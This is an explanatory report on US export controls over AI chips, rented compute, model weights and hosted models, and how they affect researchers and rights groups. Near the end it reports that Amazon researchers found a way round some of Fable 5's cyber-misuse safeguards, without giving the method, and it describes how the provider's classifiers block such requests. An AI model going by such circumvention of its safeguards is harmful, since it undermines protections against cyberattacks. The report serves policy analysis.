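# Compute Export Controls and Civil Society's Access to AI

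## What is restricted, and who is affected

Export controls on artificial intelligence require suppliers to get a government's permission before sending advanced AI chips, or services and software that depend on them, to certain places, people or uses. The United States has the widest set of controls, mainly to slow the development of military and cyber capabilities in rival states, above all China. The controls also affect people who have no part in that rivalry. US officials aimed the chip rules at buyers such as a state-backed laboratory that wants tens of thousands of chips to train a large model. But a human rights group in the same country may also have trouble getting a single chatbot account to translate witness statements. Its access depends on which country it is in, which company runs the chatbot, and what its own government allows.

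Besides rights groups, civil society includes university and independent researchers, aid groups, journalists, open-source developers and communities working on AI safety.

### Chips, rented compute, weights and hosted models

An AI chip is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run models. Anyone who owns enough of them can train a new model, or run any existing model they have a copy of, without a supplier monitoring them. Rented compute is processing power in someone else's data centre, used over the internet. The customer can do most of what an owner can, for as long as the provider keeps the account open. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture has the whole working model, and can run it privately, retrain it for another purpose or remove its safeguards. A hosted model stays on the provider's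 machines. The user sends a prompt and receives a reply but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied, and smuggled chips are hard to trace. A cloud company or model provider can close an account in minutes, so rented compute and hosted models are easier to police after the fact, but also easier to cut off by mistake.

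American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces the spread of US export controls from advanced chips to the machines that make them, then to cloud computing, and in 2026 to hosted models, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The department withdrew that order on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it removed the weights control in November 2026.

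The US government can try to enforce these controls because American firms supply so much of the world's AI compute. According to figures cited by American Action Forum, US firms accounted for 96 percent of global AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia alone accounted for 67 percent.

### Export controls and sanctions

Most of the restrictions come from two separate bodies of US law. One is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which cover goods, software and technology, including many with both civil and military uses. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

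An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry gives one or more reasons for control, and then checks a chart of countries. If the chart has an X where the reason for control meets the destination, the shipment needs a licence unless a published exception applies. If the cell is empty, the shipment may still be prohibited, because BIS also bars dealings with certain users and for certain uses, even when the goods are ordinary ones that are not on the list. BIS can also write privately to a single company to tell it that a particular transaction now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic.

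Much of what researchers produce falls outside these controls. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes most published technology and software, meaning material that is publicly available and can be shared without restriction. It also excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The research exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a company provides for the research, and neither exclusion covers hardware. A scholar can therefore be free to read a paper but have no lawful way to buy the chips needed to repeat its experiment.

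Sanctions run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) forbid dealings with certain places, organisations and people, and depend much less on the item being traded. As of October 2026, OFAC applied broad territorial sanctions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the separatist-claimed regions of Donetsk and Luhansk in Ukraine. Russia faces bans on certain categories of trade. China is not under broad sanctions. OFAC also keeps lists of sanctioned individuals and organisations, and its most severe restrictions extend to any entity if those subject to them own, in total, half or more of it.

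These prohibitions bind US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. The Iran prohibitions also bind US companies' foreign subsidiaries. The prohibitions cover services too. *Prohibited trade-related transactions with Iran; goods, technology, or services*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), bars US persons from any dealing related to supplying Iran with goods, technology or services. An American company that opens a chatbot account for someone in Tehran is supplying a service to Iran and needs a licence or an exemption.

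A single purchase by an Iranian researcher can fall under both BIS and OFAC rules. Most items on the Commerce Control List need a BIS licence for export to Iran, and OFAC separately prohibits the sale. According to BIS's *Iran export controls*, an exporter with OFAC's authorisation generally doesn't need separate permission from BIS, but an exporter who ships controlled goods without a required OFAC authorisation breaks BIS's rules too. BIS allows no licence exceptions for Iran. It reviews applications case by case if they are for humanitarian purposes or the safety of civil aviation, and generally refuses the rest.

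The restrictions on a researcher in Shanghai come mostly from BIS. American companies may sell services in China unless a narrower rule or listing applies, but advanced chips need a licence. Since November 2026, BIS has also required a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. If the laboratory and the rights group from the opening example are Chinese, US law restricts the laboratory's chip order but contains no general ban on the rights group's chatbot account. If they are Iranian, neither can deal with an American supplier without authorisation.

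The two agencies' country lists do not always match. BIS guidance in force in May 2026 still listed Syria, along with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, as under comprehensive embargo, but OFAC's October list omits Syria. An American company may therefore be allowed to sell a Syrian university a service but still need a licence to ship it equipment.

### What a licence permits

OFAC grants permission in two forms. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. A specific licence covers only the applicant, and OFAC grants it after a case-by-case review. Some dealings, such as those involving personal communications or informational materials, need neither because the law exempts them from certain sanctions programmes. BIS calls its version of the general licence a licence exception.

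GitHub, which hosts software code, holds a specific licence to serve developers in Iran. That licence does not cover rival companies with the same customers, whereas a general licence would cover every qualifying supplier. Neither kind requires a company to offer its services, so a rights group whose chatbot account would be lawful under a general licence still has to find a company willing to open it.

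### Controls inside and outside US borders

Nationality can matter even when nothing crosses a border. If a company or university in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing someone a design can count as a release if it reveals the technology. The release needs a licence only if an actual export to that country would need one. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian national who later becomes a British citizen as British, even if the person keeps Indian citizenship.

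Most deemed-export cases arise in employment, according to BIS's licensing guidelines. The rule can therefore limit what a foreign researcher may work on at an American laboratory, although the exclusions for published work and fundamental research exempt much academic work. A deemed export to an Iranian national needs a BIS licence even if OFAC has authorised it. The Anthropic order made it a live legal dispute whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as a release.

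BIS also claims authority over many foreign-made products. A foreign product falls under its rules if controlled US parts or software exceed a set share of the product's value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most tightly embargoed countries. For some items there is no minimum share. Under a further test, the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with no American parts can still be subject to BIS's rules if the factory depends on equipment that is itself the product of specified US technology. BIS applies this test to advanced AI chips whatever their destination. Products subject to the rules do not always need a licence, but a buyer cannot avoid the rules just by choosing a non-American seller.

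Some of the affected buyers are outside rival states. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS feared that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

Other governments have comparable but generally looser controls. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. Both countries control exports of the equipment to all destinations. Their rules affect whether China can make its own advanced chips, so they affect Chinese researchers only indirectly, through the chips that Chinese manufacturers can offer. An exporter that has satisfied the US rules must still satisfy those of any other country involved.

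### Company policy and blocking at home

Legal restrictions explain only some of the exclusion. Companies also choose where to offer a product, and may stay out of a country because of fraud, weak demand, security concerns or the cost of checking customers. Refusing dealings that the law allows, to avoid legal risk or expense, is usually called overcompliance. OFAC gives cautious firms little reassurance, since it does not certify that a customer is absent from its lists and does not publish a "safe list".

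A company can restrict more people than a rule requires. Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, but the company removed the models for everyone. Americans who lost access in those weeks lost it because of how Anthropic chose to comply, since no rule barred them from using the models. Location checks produce similar but smaller errors. GitHub infers users' locations from sources such as internet addresses and payment history, and warns that travel in a sanctioned region may affect an account.

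The user's own government can also block access. The Chinese and Iranian authorities both filter foreign websites, and residents cannot reach a blocked chatbot even if the U.S. government and the provider would both allow it.

These causes look much alike to users, and several can apply at once. Someone in Tehran who cannot open a chatbot may be blocked by an Iranian filter, a US sanction and a company's list of supported countries, and removing one would not restore access while the others remained. A count of blocked users therefore does not measure how many would regain access if the United States changed a rule. "Excluded country" is a convenient label for a place where law or company policy prevents residents or organisations from getting a given chip, service or model, but the cause always needs to be stated with it.

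### Delay and loss

The case for these controls is that they buy time. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, and American Action Forum argues that policymakers should expect controls to slow China's progress but not stop it. The benefit to measure is therefore how many months or years a control adds before a particular actor gains a particular dangerous capability. The measurement has to specify the actor because a chip rule might set back a national laboratory's next large model by a year and make no difference to a criminal group that uses stolen chatbot accounts.

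Measuring the harm of restrictions requires knowing what legitimate use they prevent and who is affected. An aid group that drops a project because it has no one to install a model with freely downloadable weights loses more than a doctoral student who switches to such a model and finishes a month late. Both are harmed, but they would count equally in a simple tally of those affected.

These quantities must be measured separately because they have no common unit, affect different people, and need not rise and fall together. Smugglers still get chips into banned countries. A laboratory with money and state protection may buy them and lose little time, while a university that obeys the law goes without. The control then delays the laboratory only briefly but prevents much legitimate use. A limit that applies only above a large quantity of computing power could instead delay the biggest buyers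 and leave small users alone. Both measurements also depend on guesses about how fast, without the rule, the laboratory would have progressed and whether the rights group would have had its account.

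## Limits on chips and rented computing power

Whether a supplier needs a US licence to sell an AI chip depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and, increasingly, where its eventual user is headquartered. The rules on rented compute grew out of the rules on chips and use the same measure, total processing performance (TPP).

### How BIS measures a chip

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The formal definition is

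TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network requires of it. The 2 appears because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that rate by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast, at about 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts, according to the technical note that the logistics company GOMSA (2026) reproduces. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for sparse matrices, in which many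 entries are zero, but BIS uses only the rate for dense matrices.

The main threshold for BIS's most tightly controlled chips is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 can perform more than three times as many.

TPP measures capacity, so an idle H100 counts as much as a busy one, and a TPP cap does not restrict how long anyone may run the chips. TPP also excludes how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which often determines how fast a model generates text. BIS has therefore added a separate memory limit in one of its rules for China.

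### Who needed a licence before November 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first of the current chip rules, which required a licence to export advanced chips to China. The requirement covered the whole country, so it applied to chips for a university hospital as well as chips for a military laboratory. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the China-wide requirement and widened the controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

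The 2023 rule extended licensing to most countries in BIS country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also required licences for organisations headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even when they operated elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company could therefore no longer avoid the rules by placing its chips in a subsidiary in a country to which exports did not otherwise need a licence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) dates the headquarters requirement to 17 November 2023.

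Group D:5 extends well beyond China, with more than 20 members that include Libya and Sudan, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A Sudanese university is therefore in the same category as a Chinese technology company, although nobody expects the university to train a model that threatens the United States.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone furthest. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers by the exceptions available to them. Buyers in 18 allies and partners could get chips under a broad exception (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Macau and the arms-embargoed countries had almost no exceptions. For all other countries, including Brazil and India, BIS planned to ration large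 purchases through national allocations and approved data-centre operators.

The rule's Low Processing Performance exception was for small buyers in the middle tier. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, it let each final recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year from all suppliers combined without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, far more than most universities own. According to a legal alert on JD Supra, the recipient first had to sign a certification, and sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

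The exception was closed to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, so researchers in China, Iran and Sudan could not use it. It also excluded sales through distributors, so a university that buys its servers from a local reseller, as many do, might have been unable to use it even if its order was small enough to qualify.

It is unknown how well the Diffusion Rule would have worked, because BIS gave up on enforcing it in May 2025, the month companies were due to comply. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* had given them 120 days from publication, until the middle of that month. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in that period about which parts still applied, because some had restated older BIS guidance. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) settled one such question by confirming that chips for organisations headquartered in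 Macau or an arms-embargoed country still needed a licence, since that requirement predated the rule.

In January 2026 BIS loosened its rules for China. It had generally presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips there, but it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H100 also falls below both limits.

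The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) suit large orders better than small ones. An exporter may send China no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to American customers. A qualified third-party laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users. A large cloud company can spread the cost of testing and paperwork over thousands of chips, but a university department ordering sixteen cannot. The cap on total volume also gives an exporter a commercial reason to serve its biggest customers first.

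The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. A Chinese research group that rents time on licensed H200s from a domestic cloud could therefore appear on a list held by the US government. This may not matter much to a computer vision laboratory, but a group working on a politically sensitive subject might prefer to do without the chips.

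### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until last month, the chip rules restricted owning chips much more than renting them. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them from a data centre in another country if the data centre had obtained them lawfully.

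BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that route by requiring a licence for some chip exports to data centres, though it still does not treat a remote login as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to or for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Knowledge" in BIS's regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

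The licence requirement still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Germany buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use, even though the original sale was lawful. Data centres that were supplying such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in a foreign product does not apply, so a data centre cannot avoid the control by buying a server assembled abroad.

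This control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Johnson wrongly reported that the restrictions cover data centres "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes". Chips going into those countries already needed a licence, and BIS wanted to reach data centres elsewhere that serve customers from those countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) gives the scope correctly. The control appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and a domestic chip sale is neither.

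A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It applies to all buyers, and not only to large orders. There is an exception for users that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

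These two controls treat small users very differently. A data centre in Germany could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, if it had no other customers of that kind, but a supplier needs a licence to sell eight H100s to a Brazilian university. BIS intends the rental control to stop large training runs, for which eight chips are too few. It intends the five-country control to stop smuggling, so small sales matter because smugglers can move chips in small lots.

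BIS exempted one category of use, commercial recommender systems, from the rental control. These systems choose what online shops and social media show their users, and BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Its summary of the rule includes no equivalent exemption for academic, medical or humanitarian work.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS used the same rule to remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, keeping the exception for companies that design and manufacture chips but deleting several others. The small-order exception was part of the deleted scheme, and BIS added no general substitute for it to the new requirement for the five countries.

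### What fits under 12 million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so a data centre can supply up to 757 of them to covered customers and remain below the threshold of 12 million.

How much can a user do with that many? At 16 bits, 758 H100s have a combined peak of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The result is

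758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 1/43 of the 10^26 training operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The same cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training at 8 bits could roughly halve that time, but not every calculation works at such low precision.

That is still a large amount of computing for a university. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word in the training text). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. The cluster could repeat that training seven times in 90 days, or train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about four weeks.

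Most work by researchers and civil society needs far less computing power. Adapting an existing 8-billion-parameter model to a new language with a billion tokens of text takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, or a little over four hours on eight H100s. Researchers who test open-weight models for dangerous behaviour, or study their internal workings, mostly run models that others have trained. A rights group that wants to transcribe and translate interviews might need only one chip.

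The threshold excludes some legitimate research. A safety team with 757 H100s could not train a model comparable to the leading commercial ones and study how its behaviour develops during training. Repeating a medium-sized training run dozens of times to see how results vary could also take too long on a cluster of that size. However, few academic groups anywhere could afford such work, so in most cases they would be limited by funding rather than by the rule.

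The 12 million TPP threshold is also not a firm ceiling on what one customer can rent. It limits capacity, not total use, so a customer could keep the cluster for a year and perform over 9 × 10^24 operations. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A customer could perhaps rent from two unconnected operators and stay under the threshold at each, although splitting one large training run between them would be difficult.

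### Which customers count

A threshold this high would protect nearly every small user if it applied to each of them separately, but it is unclear whether it does, or whether universities, charities and individuals count as "companies".

BIS's summary of the November rule refers to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but its explanation of the new control refers to "an entity". Neither passage defines its term or mentions universities. Wiley uses "entity" and Morrison Foerster uses "companies".

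The broader reading looks more likely for organisations. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It extends to rented compute a 2023 requirement that applies to "an entity that is headquartered in" a listed country. A university or a registered charity is an entity in the ordinary sense and has a headquarters. A private individual has no headquarters, so a doctoral student in Beijing who rents a few chips with a personal credit card is probably outside the control. If the student's university pays, the rental is probably covered. A cautious data centre would have good reason to treat both rentals as covered until BIS clarifies the rule.

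The word "headquartered" also matters for groups in exile. A Chinese rights organisation registered and run in Berlin is headquartered in Germany, so its rentals should not count toward the threshold. The same applies to a Swiss aid group with an office in Khartoum. An informal network of volunteers in several countries would find it harder to show where it is headquartered, and a data centre operator that has to check may decide the account is not worth the effort.

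Whether a data centre must add its customers' computing power together matters more to small users than the definition does. On one reading, a data centre needs a licence only if a single customer gets more than 12 million TPP. BIS's explanation refers to "an entity", which fits this reading. On the other reading, the data centre must add up what it supplies to all covered customers. The plural "companies" in the summary fits this reading better, as does Morrison Foerster's advice that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest.

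A data centre in Japan might rent 64 H100s to each of several Chinese university groups. Each group would have about 1 million TPP, one-twelfth of the threshold. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, the data centre can accept any number of these groups. If customers' chips are added together, eleven groups use 704 chips and a twelfth brings the total to 768, which is over the limit. The data centre must then apply for a licence or turn the twelfth group away, even though that group wants no more chips than the others. If a Chinese technology company already rents 750 chips there, adding even one university group exceeds the limit.

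Under the second reading, a small user's access would depend on who else rents from the same provider, which the user cannot know. A provider with limited room below the threshold would also do better to sell it to one large customer than to check who owns a dozen small ones. BIS could fix this by adding a sentence that counts each unrelated customer separately, or by leaving very small rentals out of the total. The first option would make it easier for a large company to split its rental among front companies, so BIS would need a rule on common ownership.

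### Three users

A Chinese university group that wants to own its chips needs its supplier to get a US licence. Since January 2026 BIS may grant one for H100s or H200s, but the group has to find an exporter willing to apply, and the shipment must pass the laboratory test and fit within the volume cap. Some Chinese universities, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology, are on BIS's list of restricted organisations and face further barriers whatever they want to buy. For an unlisted university, renting is easier. A group needs no licence to rent 64 H100s from a data centre outside China as long as the data centre's total for covered customers, however BIS counts it, stays below 12 million TPP. The rule leaves this group's work largely possible, and the group's main risk is that providers will stop accepting Chinese customers.

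Under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, a Brazilian public university could have bought more than fifty clusters of 32 H100s a year without a licence if it dealt directly with the seller. Each cluster has a combined TPP of about 500,000. While BIS was not enforcing the rule, the university needed no US licence at all. Since 19 November, its supplier has needed one even for a single cluster. A shipment that was already on its way may qualify for a 30-day grace period, but an order that had only been placed does not appear to.

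Buying the chips second-hand in Brazil does not avoid the licence requirement, which also covers transfers within the country. A Brazilian bank that wanted to donate its old AI servers to the university would need a licence.

The university can still rent computing power. An American cloud company can bring chips into Brazil without a licence if its supplier meets the reporting requirements, and Brazilian customers do not count toward the 12 million TPP because Brazil is not under a US arms embargo. The university's researchers may therefore use the same kind of chip in the same city, but as customers of an American company. Renting may suit a group with a short project. A group that processes confidential health records, or wants equipment that will keep working after its grant ends, loses the benefits it sought by buying, and its access becomes easier to cut off.

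OFAC sanctions cover any rental of computing power by an Iranian group, however small or short. Iran is in group D:5, so a rental of eight chips would be far below BIS's threshold. But that threshold determines only when BIS requires a licence for the chips in a data centre, and does not lift the sanctions.

The Iranian group might look for a provider with no American connections, perhaps in China. But if that provider's chips were exported under the January 2026 rule, the exporter's application had to list any remote users located in Iran. A provider that hopes to get more licensed chips therefore has an obvious reason to turn those users away. Raising the 12 million TPP threshold, or counting each customer separately, would help the Chinese group considerably but would not help the Iranian group.

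### Bills in Congress and comments on the rule

Congress has considered giving BIS more direct power over rented compute. According to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. The bill then needed Senate approval. By March, the law firm Latham & Watkins was advising exporters about it in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

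The bill would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its authority over exports. BIS could then require a licence for the rental of computing power. At present it has to regulate rentals through its controls on chips, which is why the November rule depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers and does not seem to cover data centres in the United States. The new power could cover both large and small accounts, and it could make the rules more precise, since BIS could set a limit for each customer instead of each data centre. The effect on researchers would depend on the regulations BIS wrote afterwards.

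As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. A university in São Paulo might benefit, because confirming that its chips are still on campus would weaken the argument for treating every Brazilian buyer as a smuggling risk. A rights group might be less comfortable owning equipment that reports its location.

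The November rule could change before either bill takes effect. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it came into force before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for industry to raise. Universities have at least as much reason to raise them, and to ask for a small-order exception in the five countries. EconoTimes reports that Singapore's government is consulting affected companies about the effect on business.

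Commenting on the rule is harder for some of the people it affects. BIS asks online commenters to put their name, or their organisation's, on the file, and it publishes the submissions. It allows companies to keep business secrets confidential if they also provide a public version. A research group in China that wants to tell the US government why it needs American chips would have to consider how its own government might react.

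## Limits on model weights and hosted models

The chip rules limit how much computing power foreign users can get. The US government has also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 it required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two hosted models. Neither control is still in force. The weights control affected civil society very little because it did not cover freely downloadable models. The June order lasted less than three weeks and cut off users in every country, including the United States.

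### Copying a model and switching one off

The weights of a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters take up one terabyte. They fit on a portable drive and take a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection. Producing them is far harder, since a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,500 H100s for ninety days under the assumptions used earlier for rented clusters.

Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights avoids the expense of training it and can make more copies for almost nothing. BIS worried that a single leak could give a terrorist organisation permanent access to all of a model's capabilities.

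Anyone with a copy of a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Just loading a terabyte of weights takes the memory of thirteen H100s, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. Chip controls therefore restrict what people can do with a large model even after they have downloaded or stolen it, and the restriction affects a university as much as a hostile intelligence service.

The provider of a hosted model keeps control after the customer has signed up. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic also reviews past use for signs of misuse, which is partly why it required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days.

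This oversight has drawbacks for users. A rights group that pastes witness statements into such a model leaves a copy with an American company for a month. It would avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machine. The classifiers also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic deliberately set them to leave a margin of safety.

### The control on closed weights

As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created a new classification, 4E091, to control the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It used training compute as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It chose not to set a lower threshold because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones.

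BIS intended to refuse most applications, but it set much easier terms for the 18 allies and partners that also had easy access to chips. Companies headquartered in those countries could keep controlled weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. The control also covered closed weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US rules.

Published weights were exempt, however large the model. A developer could also train published weights further and keep the result private without the controls applying to it. This extra training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. That is at least 400,000 times what the earlier example of adapting a small model to a new language would need.

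BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Each strong new open-weight release could therefore reduce the number of models the control covered. BIS did not limit this provision to American releases, so a Chinese company could have freed an American competitor's weights from the licence requirement by publishing a better model.

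BIS's reasons for exempting published weights directly concern civil society. It wanted small, independent groups to be able to study model safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and it noted that small firms had built many of the leading translation applications on open-weight models. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and the government said it would keep watching for new risks.

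Because of the exemption, 4E091 did not stop researchers in excluded countries from downloading the same open weights as researchers in Boston. But websites could still refuse to serve them, and they still needed chips to run the models. BIS also considered these models weaker than the best closed ones. The licence requirement was not the reason a university in Khartoum lacked closed weights, however. Developers kept those weights to themselves, so universities in rich countries could not get them either.

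Most people outside the AI companies used hosted versions of the models, and BIS placed no new restrictions on these. BIS wanted access through applications and application programming interfaces (APIs, which let one program send requests to another) to continue worldwide while the weights stayed in secure places. A Brazilian university could therefore have used a model through an API even if BIS would have refused to let the model's weights go to Brazil.

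BIS removed 4E091 along with most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster reports. This made little difference to excluded users, because published weights were already exempt from 4E091 and still fall outside BIS's regulations as published material.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

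Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

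The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It took effect at once, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

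The government explained its actions mostly through officials' comments to the press. One told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the company's account alongside a fuller one from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the weakness was grave, that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had used the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

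Anthropic said that the reported method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially stop all new releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic also said that officials had given it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details.

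Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. The company ran the tests itself and had a great deal at stake. But Commerce published no opposing technical case, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the department "never explained" the controls. On the public evidence, the danger looks smaller than Sacks suggested. His claim that Anthropic refused to cooperate is harder to judge because both sides were describing private conversations.

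Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Zafar says the partners included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

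The model with fewer safeguards came back first, for large organisations that the government already trusted, and the version built for the public was the last to return. This sequence makes sense if the aim is to protect power grids and banks quickly, but it meant that universities and rights groups had to wait until the whole order was lifted.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the model was slightly less useful to some users when they regained access.

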